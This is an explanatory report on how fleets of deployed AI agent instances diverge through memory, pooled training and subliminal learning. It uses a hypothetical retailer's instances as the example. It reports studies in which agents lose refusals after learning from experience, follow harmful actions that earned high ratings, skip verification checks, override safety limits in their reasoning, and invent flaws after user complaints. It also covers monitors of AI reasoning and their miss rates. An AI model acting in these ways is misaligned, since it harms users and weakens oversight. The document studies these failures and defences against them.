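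When a teacher model gets its trait from an instruction, its weights don't change. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how such an instruction acts much like a fixed addition to the model's internal activity, and how the student learns a matching addition. The retailer's instances are similar because their habits come from text in memory.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model, contrary to what early experiments suggested, but is much stronger with one. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19%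 and 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually requires the same surrounding text in training and in use. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt and 12.9% without it.

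A fleet comes close to meeting these conditions, since its instances share a base model and often the same opening instructions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight training tasks besides lists of numbers, including summarisation, and describes a method for detecting and preventing it. Dang and colleagues found that student models trained on filtered records of an agent's harmless tasks can inherit its tendency to delete things.

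But each of these students learned from one teacher with a strong trait, whereas instance 62 would supply about 1% of the retailer's pool. Traits that differ between instances may largely cancel out, but a trait they all share would not. The retailer could check by training a second model on the same tasks done by copies with empty memories and comparing the two models. The comparison should cover more than refunds, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

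### How much pooled experience is worth

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that pooled experience is the main advantage of workers that can be copied. When a human employee learns something, colleagues have to learn it again from a manual, a conversation or their own mistakes. An AI model could learn from the work of all its copies and pass the result to every one of them.

Sharing experience helps most with rare events. Suppose a fault affects one order in 10,000 and each instance handles 50 orders a day. A single instance would encounter the fault about once every 200 days, while a fleet of a hundred would encounter it about every two days. Sharing helps less with common cases, because the uncertainty in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases make the estimate only ten times as precise.

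Whether pooling is the main advantage depends on how much of a job must be learned by doing it. The packaging robots succeeded 79.2% of the time before they pooled experience, and an operator could have copied that skill to any number of machines. Pooling then removed 23 of the 25 failures. If a worker is useful only once it almost never fails, that improvement may be worth more than all the skill the robots had before pooling.

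The argument also assumes that the fleet's owner is allowed to use the records. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) notes that an agent's experience is often mixed with user data, internal knowledge and business rules, which makes raw records hard to share. Two competing retailers might run instances of the same model and refuse to pool what those instances learn. Each pool would then cover only one company's fleet, which is much smaller than the total number of copies. Companies could share only the changes in weights and keep the records to themselves, but those changes may also contain memorised details.

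Pooled lessons also have to be compatible. If instances in two countries learn opposite rules about late returns, retraining on their combined records has an advantage over averaging because the model can learn both rules, provided each record includes its country. Removing customers' addresses to protect their privacy could remove that information, and the same complaint would then lead to a refund in some training records and a refusal in others.

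## Whether instances acquire preferences of their own

After three days, instance 62 offers refunds much more often than it did at the start, and instance 17 offers replacements. One might say they now prefer different things. An *acquired preference* here means a choice tendency that is due to the instance's history, is stable across sessions and wordings, and persists even when the instance must give up something it would otherwise choose, such as a lower price. The definition covers only behaviour, because what a model says about its opinions is a poor guide to what it does. It leaves open whether the instance feels anything.

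Instance 62's refunds don't yet meet the definition of a preference. They earn five-star ratings, so the instance hasn't given up anything to grant them, and nobody has tested whether it still grants them when the wording changes.

### Other causes of a steady choice

Suppose the retailer also lets its instances book a courier for each replacement. The two couriers, Arrow and Beacon, charge the same, and fresh copies choose each half the time. Instance 17 now chooses Arrow for 85% of its bookings.

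A copy that favours Arrow may have an instruction to do so. If the operator's files recommend Arrow, every copy with those files will favour Arrow from its first booking, before it has any history.

The instance may also be acting on a note about what a customer likes. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes preferences that form through repeated choices and persist across situations. These are the user's preferences, which the agent stores as beliefs about the user. An instance with such a note would book Arrow only for that customer, whereas a preference of its own would affect other customers' parcels too. The instance may also fail to act on a note. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 user preferences, and even the best systems acted properly on at most two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. Finding "prefers Arrow" in a memory folder therefore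 doesn't show that the instance chooses Arrow.

The tendency could be a passing state. In the simulated worlds of Alisch and colleagues, the emotions and traits that an agent expressed in its reasoning predicted its behaviour over the following hours, even after the researchers subtracted that agent's average. This signal halved every 1 to 1.5 hours. At that rate, at most about 6% would remain after six hours, so a tester who returns the next day will mostly avoid it.

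An instance's apparent preference could also be due to chance. If a hundred identical copies each make 20 bookings, choosing at random between two couriers each time, there is a 23% chance that at least one copy will choose the same courier 17 times or more.

### A tendency that depends on one memory entry

In its first week, instance 17 wrote in its memory that Beacon had lost a parcel and the customer was furious. The retailer tests a fork of the instance and a fresh copy, with these invented results:

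| Test | Fresh copy chooses Arrow | Instance 17 chooses Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prices | 50% | 85% |
| Equal prices, a week later, in other words | 50% | 82% |
| Arrow costs $2 more | 10% | 45% |
| Equal prices, without the entry about Beacon | – | 51% |
| Equal prices, without an unrelated entry of the same length | – | 84% |

The last row is a necessary control, because models sometimes change their behaviour when only the layout of their text changes. Here, deleting an unrelated entry made no difference.

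Instance 17 has an acquired preference for Arrow under the definition, though "preference" may seem an odd word for something that deleting one line of text removes. The tendency held for a week, persisted through rewording and cost money. Its disappearance after the deletion is good evidence that it came from the instance's history. Deleting the line is also an easy way for the retailer to remove the preference.

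If the tendency had survived the deletion, history could still have caused it, because the memory also contains records of many successful bookings with Arrow. Ruling history out would require emptying the whole memory.

Who wrote the entry also matters when the retailer wants to know whether other instances will develop a preference for Arrow by themselves. If the retailer pastes the entry into a fresh copy, that copy may choose Arrow just as often, but the preference then comes from the operator and is part of the configuration.

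A more serious objection is that instance 17 may only *believe* that Beacon loses parcels. Its aim of getting goods to customers may not have changed since the first day. A tester could show it convincing figures that Beacon now loses fewer parcels than Arrow. If it then switches to Beacon, a belief about lost parcels probably explained its choices. If it keeps paying $2 extra for Arrow, that belief doesn't explain them. The definition includes both cases because both make copies choose differently, but new information can correct a mistaken belief.

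### Why the choice has to cost something

Experiments with free choices can be misleading about where a tendency comes from. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then had every agent make a series of separate decisions, with or without a record of those rounds.

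The agent could only give the ten points away in the free version, but could also keep them in the costly version. The table shows how many more points agents gave to their own group than to the other when they saw only the group names, and how much seeing the record of the ten rounds added to that difference.

| Model | Names only: free | Names only: costly | Added by history: free | Added by history: costly |
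|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With free choices, the first two models seem to favour their group because of its name. With costly choices, most of the favouritism comes from history. History added so little in the free version partly because agents already gave most of the points to their own group based on names alone, which left little room for an increase.

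Chen also had agents read artificial histories of how the two groups had treated each other. When the history showed equal treatment, favouritism fell to about zero. When it showed their own group favouring the other, the agents also favoured the other group. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models tested, so the favouritism depends on the content of the history.

GPT-6 Astra also responded strongly to an artificial history of favouritism, although it showed almost no favouritism after playing the ten rounds itself. Its agents had presumably divided their points evenly during those rounds, so they had no favouritism to imitate. A model that can acquire a preference therefore may not acquire one from its own experience.

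Some of these tendencies disappear when the task is reworded. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. For the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings. But Chen supplied the history in the prompt for each decision. A deployed instance would have to record the relevant events itself and find them again in later sessions, which the experiment doesn't test.

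### Separating history from noise

The retailer could measure a preference as the number of extra dollars an instance will pay for Arrow, with negative numbers for Beacon. The results will vary between instances, and also between repeated tests of the same instance. If σ²*ᵦ* is the variance between instances, σ²*𝓌* the variance within an instance and *m* the number of tests per instance, then the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences between instances is

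σ²*ᵦ* / (σ²*ᵦ* + σ²*𝓌*/*m*)

Suppose the variance in test scores is 4 between instances and 12 within them. With one test per instance, differences between instances account for 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%, of the variance in scores. With the mean of ten tests per instance, they account for 4 / (4 + 1.2), or 77%. Reaching 90% takes 27 tests per instance.

The same share determines how far to trust an unusual result. Suppose one test of an instance comes out $8 above the fleet's average. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the instance's true value is only $2 above average. If the mean of ten tests is $8 above average, the best estimate is about $6 above.

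In practice, the retailer has to estimate the variances from its own tests. It might test a hundred instances ten times each and find that the variance among an instance's ten results averages 12, while the variance among the hundred instances' means is 5.2. Noise contributes 12/10 = 1.2 to the variance of the means, which leaves 4 for real differences between instances.

This works only if the ten tests take place in separate sessions and use different wordings. Ten tests in one session would share whatever state the instance was in at the time, and the calculation would count that state as part of the instance. Changing the wording between tests prevents a reaction to one phrase from looking like a preference.

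### Separating history from configuration

A real difference between two instances may come from their configurations rather than their histories. Comparing each instance with a fresh copy that has the same configuration and an empty memory shows whether the instance's history has changed it, even if other instances have changed in the same way.

To find out how much of the variety in a fleet comes from history, an operator needs several copies of each configuration, and each copy needs its own history. Differences between copies of the same configuration come from history, and consistent differences between configuration averages come from configuration. If the variance of 4 consists of 3 between configurations and 1 between copies of the same configuration, history explains a quarter of the real differences.

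The operator can also vary the histories on purpose. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, did something similar with groups of agents that discuss a question until their answers converge. Yang started groups from different average answers and checked whether their final averages depended on the starting ones. When asked how much of the Earth is water, groups of Qwen agents ended up near 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, so the answer came from the model. Groups running on DeepSeek or Gemini stayed close to their starting average.

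The retailer could give half its copies a week in which Beacon loses parcels and the other half a week in which Arrow does. If both halves then prefer Arrow equally strongly, that preference comes from the weights or the configuration.

### Evidence that identical agents grow apart

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) reported an early result of this kind in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. Their LLM agents started out identical, talked to each other in a group, and came to differ in behaviour, emotions and personality type. The differences depended on the spatial scale of the interactions. The agents also made things up, and as these inventions spread, the vocabulary of their conversations grew.

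The agents had no assigned characters, so their configuration can't explain why they came to differ. But agents that have just had different conversations have different text in their contexts, so a difference in measured personality could be temporary. Showing that it was a preference would require testing the agents again in new sessions, with choices that require them to give something up.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, found a much clearer separation, but the design builds in the feedback that produces it. The main experiment uses no language model. In each run, a program simulates five agents, each in one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. Each agent also has an "experience", three numbers that change randomly and separately for each agent.

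At each step, the program compares the behaviour assigned to the agent's current state with the agent's experience. A good match raises that agent's score for the state. A higher score makes the agent enter the state more often, which gives it more chances to raise the score further, much as in the urn model.

All scores started at zero. After 600 steps, each agent typically had one dominant state, and the five agents in a run had an average of 2.8 different dominant states among them. Five independent random picks from four states would give about 3.05 different states on average. When Liu set the learning rate to zero, so that the scores never changed, no agent developed a dominant state.

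In another experiment, Liu made each agent's dominant state count against it after 300 steps. All 150 agents eventually switched to a different one, in a median of 152 steps. So the tendency lasted for a while after it started to count against the agent, then changed with new experience.

Liu used a language model only after the simulation had finished. DeepSeek-Chat was given each agent's final profile and told to speak in the first person, consistently with that profile. These interviews shared less wording than interviews based on the undifferentiated profiles (an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.39). A model following a role instruction would be expected to produce this result, since the profile already described the character. The simulation shows that feedback and luck are enough to make identical agents diverge, but it does not show that agents built on language models have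 this feedback unless a designer adds it.

### Weak individual tastes on Moltbook

If deployed agents develop individual tastes, their past choices should help predict their next ones. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested this on Moltbook. They used nine weeks of activity by almost 80,000 agents to predict which forums each agent would newly join in the tenth week. The table shows how many of those forums appeared in a list of ten recommendations, averaged across agents.

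| Basis of the recommendations | Share found |
|---|---|
| Most popular forums | 2.3% |
| Forums that share members with those the agent already uses | 2.4% |
| A learned profile of the agent's tastes | 1.5% |
| Forums that similar agents use | 1.5% |
| Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.6% |

Learning each agent's tastes produced worse predictions than recommending the same popular forums to every agent. Recommending forums based on shared members used the agent's own past, but was statistically no better than recommending the popular ones.

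The agents' public descriptions of themselves hardly helped predict which forums they joined either. An agent that described itself as a cryptocurrency expert, for instance, was not reliably more likely to join cryptocurrency forums. Predictions based on descriptions alone identified 0.1% of the forums agents joined, and adding descriptions to the better methods did not consistently improve the results.

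Lack of data doesn't fully explain the result. For agents with at least a hundred posts and comments, the learned profile found 0.24% of the new forums and the shared-member method found 0.84%. New forums are harder to predict for very active agents, but the extra data should have helped the learned profile more than the other method. Predictions about people also usually get worse as the gap between the training data and the test grows, because people's tastes drift. Li and colleagues left a gap of up to four weeks, and their predictions about agents got no worse.

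However, the test excludes forums that an agent had already used, so it would miss the most obvious sign of a preference, an agent returning to the same forum every day. Li and colleagues also couldn't see each agent's underlying model, configuration files or memory. They note that agents with richer memories might be easier to predict, and many of the agents they studied probably carried little from one session to the next. The result is therefore much better evidence about agents with little memory than about instances that keep records for months.

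### Group effects that shrink under controls

Some apparent individuality may come from how researchers design their simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six standards, including whether agents interact, whether they remember, and whether the instructions already contain the result. It found that 91.1% violated at least one.

The researchers also repeated five experiments with better controls. In a study of fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. In a study of friendships and enmities, agents who could see everyone's relationships arranged them 61% of the time into the stable patterns that a well-known theory predicts. When agents had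 to work out the relationships from conversation, they did so 34% of the time.

In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster when the instructions no longer required accuracy. Agents also followed the majority opinion less often when they had to infer it from a discussion. But the fifth result held up, as a few agents in a growing social network still gained many more friends than the rest even when none could see how many friends the others had.

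The paper says the reported effects "often vanish or reverse", but its figures mostly show them becoming much smaller. These were also group effects, which the original studies compared with human society, so the audit doesn't directly test whether a single agent acquires preferences.

Two faults in a test could make a preference seem acquired when it isn't. The instance may have been instructed to show it, as happened with the fake news. Or the model may recognise the experiment and produce the expected result. Six current models correctly inferred what a study was testing from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Earlier models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot, so this problem may be getting worse. A tester can reduce it by hiding the choice in ordinary work, for example by recording which courier the instance books while it deals with a customer's complaint.

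### Pairs that formed again in other worlds

Even without such faults, a tendency that appears only after days of interaction may have been likely from the start. Alisch and colleagues could check this because they ran their world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point. In every run, most contacts soon ended while some pairs kept talking. The researchers counted a pair as lasting if it stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row, and about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each run qualified.

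These agents paired up without being told to and dropped most of their other contacts. Some of the same pairs formed again in other worlds, where the agents had different histories, so the pairings in one world may not show that the agents had come to prefer each other's company.

| Worlds in which the pair formed | Pairs observed | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 174 | 188.8 |
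| 3 or more | 56 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 2.2 |

Pairs that formed in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, and pairs that formed in at least five were 2.7 times as common. The chance figures come from randomising who each agent's lasting partners were in each world while keeping the number of partners the same. The worlds shared only what the researchers fixed in advance, such as the weights, the personas and the schedules, so some of the preferences that seemed acquired in any one world must have come from the starting configuration.

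An agent's starting configuration also seems to have partly determined how sociable it became. If every pair had been equally likely to form, chance would have produced only 3.5 pairs that recurred in at least four worlds. The chance figure rises to 12.2 because the same agents tended to have many partners in one world after another.

Even with these effects, which pairs form can still depend heavily on history and luck. Of the 544 different pairs that formed across the ten worlds, 370 formed in only one. About 11 more pairs recurred in at least four worlds than expected by chance.

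Two agents were more likely to stay in contact if, when they first met, both expressed themselves in ways that stood out from the rest and resembled each other. Their contact was 24% to 30% more likely than average to last, depending on whether the researchers measured emotions or traits. Agents with similar personalities were no more likely to form lasting pairs, and reading the configuration files would not have revealed which pairs were likely to recur.

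The recurrence may also be specific to this setup. It did not appear in ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout, where no pair formed in four or more worlds, although 1.9 such pairs would be expected by chance. It also did not appear with three other sets of personas, but each set had only five worlds, too few to detect an effect of this size. Since the agents had no tasks, they gave up little by talking to a favourite partner, so even the pairs that formed in only one world don't meet the full definition of an acquired preference.

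The fifty agents had different personas, but the retailer's hundred instances share one set of files, so an inclination that was there from the start would show up as the same preference in many of them. If instance 17 comes to prefer Arrow, the retailer should therefore check how many of the other 99 do too. If 80 do, and Beacon hasn't lost their parcels, the preference probably comes more from the shared weights and files than from anything that happened to instance 17.

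## How experience changes an instance's safety

Learning to prefer one courier does little harm, but the same kind of learning can affect whether an instance refuses a dangerous request or checks an account number before it pays. The retailer tested a fresh copy before launch and now needs to know whether a running instance can become less safe than that copy just by serving ordinary customers.

Let *S*(*K*) be the share of test tasks on which an agent behaves safely after *K* updates to its memory, instructions, tools or weights. The change in safety is

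Δ*S* = *S*(*K*) − *S*(0)

with the same tasks on both sides. A negative value means that the agent has become less safe. Shao and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind *misevolution*, and Das and colleagues speak of *endogenous misalignment* when ordinary tasks and feedback cause them without an attacker.

### Coding lessons that weakened refusals

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it used. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful programs. The agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and succeeded in writing harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. So Δ*S* is −45 percentage points if only refusals count as safe, and −20 points if failed attempts also count.

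It isn't obvious why lessons about fixing software had this effect, since they contain no advice to write malware. One possibility is that any long addition to the context weakens a model's refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones. For comparison, they replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out.

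| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the effect comes from what the experience contains. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the records describe how to get things done but almost never when to stop. Fetching more records at once made agents less safe, even though each record was harmless. A five-point rise for one model could be chance, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons in a related test of seven models on three sets of harmful tasks.

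Some of the measured loss of safety reflects a gain in skill. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In some of them, the fresh copy had not refused the harmful task and had failed only because it got the output format wrong. Experience fixed the format, and the agent then completed the task. This explained between 18% and 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe in a simulated household, depending on the model, and at most 17% in the browser.

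### Ratings that reward the wrong action

An agent can also learn a harmful habit because people reward it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave each model one of them with a new request. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In a medical case, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. No model behaved unsafely when given the requests without the histories.

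*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eleven newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for five of them, averaged over the four fields. The last column shows the results with an added prompt meant to prevent the problem.

| Model | No history | With history | With history and a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
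| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven models became much less safe, so the problem persisted in the models of 2025. But the study isn't an independent replication, because it comes from the same laboratory as the earlier one and several people worked on both. Each field also has only ten cases, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

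Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these histories completely, but it became less safe in the browser tests above. Liu and colleagues also had agents build a tool for one task and then gave them a similar, more sensitive task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused its tool unsafely in 40% of those cases. A model's safety after one kind of experience is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to other kinds.

Prompting only partly restores refusals. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

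Histories written by researchers can give a misleading picture of how an agent's own experience would affect it. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience succeeded on 46% of tasks after doing the earlier task themselves, but on 88% after receiving a written history with a step for checking the result, which they copied. In the refund and medical cases, written histories could instead make agents look worse than their own experience would, since the histories were written to make a bad shortcut look good. Those results show how easily a model follows such a history, but real customers may seldom produce one.

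### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Shao and colleagues also followed two agents over time. A small Qwen model trained itself for 200 steps on coding tasks it had made up, and its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell gradually. A customer-service agent with a fixed model and a growing memory went through 100 simulated conversations. It stayed safe until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

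This difference makes sense because a training step usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas a single note can add a complete rule that the harness fetches for every similar customer. But the memory result comes from one simulation, with ten test questions every ten rounds. The unsafe rates of Zhao and colleagues' memory agents instead rose quickly at the beginning and stayed high, with no recovery in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

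Sudden changes are easy to miss in a fleet. Suppose that on any day, each of the retailer's hundred instances has a 1% chance of an event like that refund, and that an instance which has changed stays changed. The expected share of changed instances after *t* days is

1 − 0.99*ᵗ*

About 10% of instances no longer behave like the fresh copy after ten days, and about 45% after sixty. The fleet's average safety declines smoothly, although no single instance's does. If the retailer tests one randomly chosen instance on day ten, there is a 90% chance that it still behaves like the fresh copy.

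### Permissions that spread to other tasks

A harmful lesson can start with something true that the agent applies too widely, rather than with a bad decision or a misleading rating. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it needn't keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

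The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with much higher stakes. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without the note, both did so in less than 1%. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without bothering the user.

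Much of this comes from dropping a condition. Suppose acting without confirmation is right in situation *c*₀ and harmful everywhere else. If the note says "in *c*₀, act without asking" and the agent follows it exactly, it does no harm. If the note says only "act without asking", the agent's rate of harmful actions becomes

*P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀)

which is the probability that the next situation *x* is a different one. Instance 62 made this mistake when its summary left out that the goods had to be damaged. Of 599 notes that Liang and colleagues had rated, 93% gave a broader permission than the user had.

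But better notes would solve only part of the problem. When the agents received the original conversation instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. They extended the permission to other actions even though the conversation showed plainly that it concerned a small chore.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes the same risk in everyday conversations, which can gradually lead an agent to ask for confirmation less often, use more powerful tools and skip safety checks.

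### A twin that never learns

Das and colleagues designed SEABENCH to test whether an agent's own updates cause later failures. The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, bills and health records. The benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five tasks the agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests. In each sequence, the agent can change only one of three things: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and saved procedures.

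The learning tasks contain ordinary requests to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. In one run, an agent responded by changing a tool to hide private details only on request instead of by default. This may save time when users view their own records, but it is dangerous when the next request comes from an employer.

Each agent has a non-updating counterpart that runs on the same model and receives the same tasks, so if only the updated agent reveals a private detail, the difference must come from the updates or from chance.

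Ruling out chance takes many pairs of attempts. If the updates had no effect, the updated agent and its twin would each fail alone about equally often. Across 3,435 paired attempts, only the updated agent failed in 514 and only the twin failed in 242. This is strong evidence that the updates made failures more common. But the attempts include many versions of the same tasks, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

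The comparison shows the combined effect of all of an agent's updates. To check whether a particular update caused the difference, a tester would need another twin that lacks only that update, much as the retailer deleted only the entry about Beacon.

### Why the headline rates are not base rates

SEABENCH's main results are much more dramatic than those paired attempts.

| | Safety failures | Share of tests |
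|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 of 240 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 of 240 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 of 240 | 30.0% |
| All updated agents | 316 of 720 | 43.9% |
| All twins | 0 of 720 | 0% |

Failures were most common after changes to tools and saved procedures, at 55.8%. The rate was 38.8% for changes to standing instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory handling.

These figures come from a search for failures. A program tries a version of each safety test and rewrites it up to five times to find one that the updated agent fails and its twin passes. The twins have a perfect record because the search selects tests they pass.

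Such a search can find apparent failures even where the updates do nothing. Suppose two identical agents each fail a test 25% of the time. In any one attempt, the chance that the first fails and the second passes is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. In six attempts, the chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.1875)⁶ ≈ 71%

Das and colleagues guard against this by counting a failure only if a language model judge can trace it to an earlier update. The judge can make mistakes, but without it the main failure rates would be almost impossible to interpret.

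Across all attempts, which give a better idea of the effect's size, updated agents failed 32% and twins failed 24%, so Δ*S* was about −8 points. This figure still doesn't estimate the effect in ordinary work, because the tests were designed to get agents to apply a lesson where it doesn't belong.

The rate in ordinary work depends on how often a misleading memory comes up as well as on how the agent responds to it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) keeps these two apart, and together they give

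*P*(violation) = *P*(misleading memory fetched) × *P*(violation given that memory)

Liang and colleagues loaded the note into every session and chose only tasks that it didn't fit, which sets the first factor close to 1. Suppose the retailer's harness fetches a misleading note in one conversation out of 200, and the instance then acts wrongly 60% of the time. The overall rate is 0.3%. A hundred instances handling 50 orders a day each would still take about 15 wrong actions a day.

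### Catching failures in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an unsafe lesson often shows up in that reasoning. Das and colleagues found that updated agents running on Kimi K2.5 kept unsupported claims in 70% of their reasoning texts, compared with 43% for the twins. The updated agents overrode a safety limit in 39% of their texts, compared with 21% for the twins.

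A monitor that reads these texts caught about seven in ten harmful responses and wrongly flagged about one in ten safe ones. About five in six of its alarms were correct, but 41% of the test responses were harmful. If 1% were harmful, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct, and the retailer's staff would spend most of their review time on harmless conversations.

The monitor caught about 90% of harmful responses after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools. An agent can call an unsafe tool after reasoning that seems harmless, so the operator would have to inspect the tool as well.

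### Better at the job, and sometimes more careful

An operator who switches off learning also loses the improvement it can bring in task completion. On the same 720 tests, SEABENCH's updated agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. Completion improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and update type. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which completed fewer tasks when it changed its tools. The changed tools were less useful outside the task that had prompted the change.

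*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments involving an attacker, in which nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious. Agents saved procedures from these tasks along with useful ones. Of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, 15 became better at harmless tasks, while 17 completed more of the malicious ones. All of the safety tests had a safe solution, so the agents could do well without failing them. The paper also offers some evidence that better control over learning can preserve most of its benefits.

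Mao and colleagues then added checks that ran when an agent saved a procedure and when it later used one. Harm in new, harmless sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and success on harmless tasks during the learning phase stayed within 0.4 points. But the checks reduced success in the new sessions because they sometimes removed useful steps. A gentler version kept that success within 1.3 points of its level without the checks and still reduced harm by 16 points.

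Experience can also make an agent more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to an agent's memory, they prevented most of the rise in harmful actions, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused some of those too. Liang and colleagues saw a similar overreaction after users complained about feedback that had missed errors. With notes from those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Neither agent had learned to tell the risky cases from the others, as a careful instance should.

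Designers can try to teach that distinction directly. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a memory for household robots that stores lessons about how and when to deal with a hazard and revises them after checking what happened.

Contact with other agents on Moltbook had a good effect on safety. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use the network for 48 hours and edit their own personality files. They then tested one agent's rewritten file with four models against 30 attacks hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120, and no model did worse. What the agents read may explain this, as 34 of the network's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. But all four results depend on one file, and the attacks tested only one kind of safety, so an agent that has become wary of strange web pages may still pay out refunds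 too easily.

A long history does not always cause a large change. The best agent that Arike and colleagues tested kept almost perfectly to its assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens, despite pressure to pursue other goals. But every model they tested drifted to some degree. They measured this drift within a single long context, with no notes passed between sessions.

### What real fleets could add

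None of these experiments follows deployed instances with real customers for months. Most of the notes in *The Memory Trap* came from a single conversation. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which also simulates users who reward risky shortcuts, runs for three rounds. At 50 orders a day, even 800 steps may be only a few weeks of work for one of the retailer's instances. A real instance would also gather many ordinary notes, which might crowd the harmful ones out of its search results or, as the browser experiments suggest, add to its general tendency to act.

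*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which covers 683 papers, found few studies that check whether a problem stays fixed once the agent starts learning again. This matters for instance 62 because it could relearn the deleted rule from its old refund cases.

The experiments also report averages across runs, which reveal little about how much copies of one agent differ in safety after similar amounts of use. A fall of eight points across the retailer's fleet could mean that all hundred instances fail a little more often, or that 92 are unchanged and eight now fail every test. The retailer could repair the eight by resetting their memories, but if all hundred had changed, it would have to look for a shared cause.

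## Failures that copies have in common

Suppose a flaw in the shared weights makes the model read "04/03" as 3 April, even when the customer writes the day first and means 4 March. Any of the retailer's instances can then misjudge whether an order is still within the 30-day refund limit. Instances 17 and 62 now handle refunds and couriers differently, but both have this flaw, and clearing their memories wouldn't remove it.

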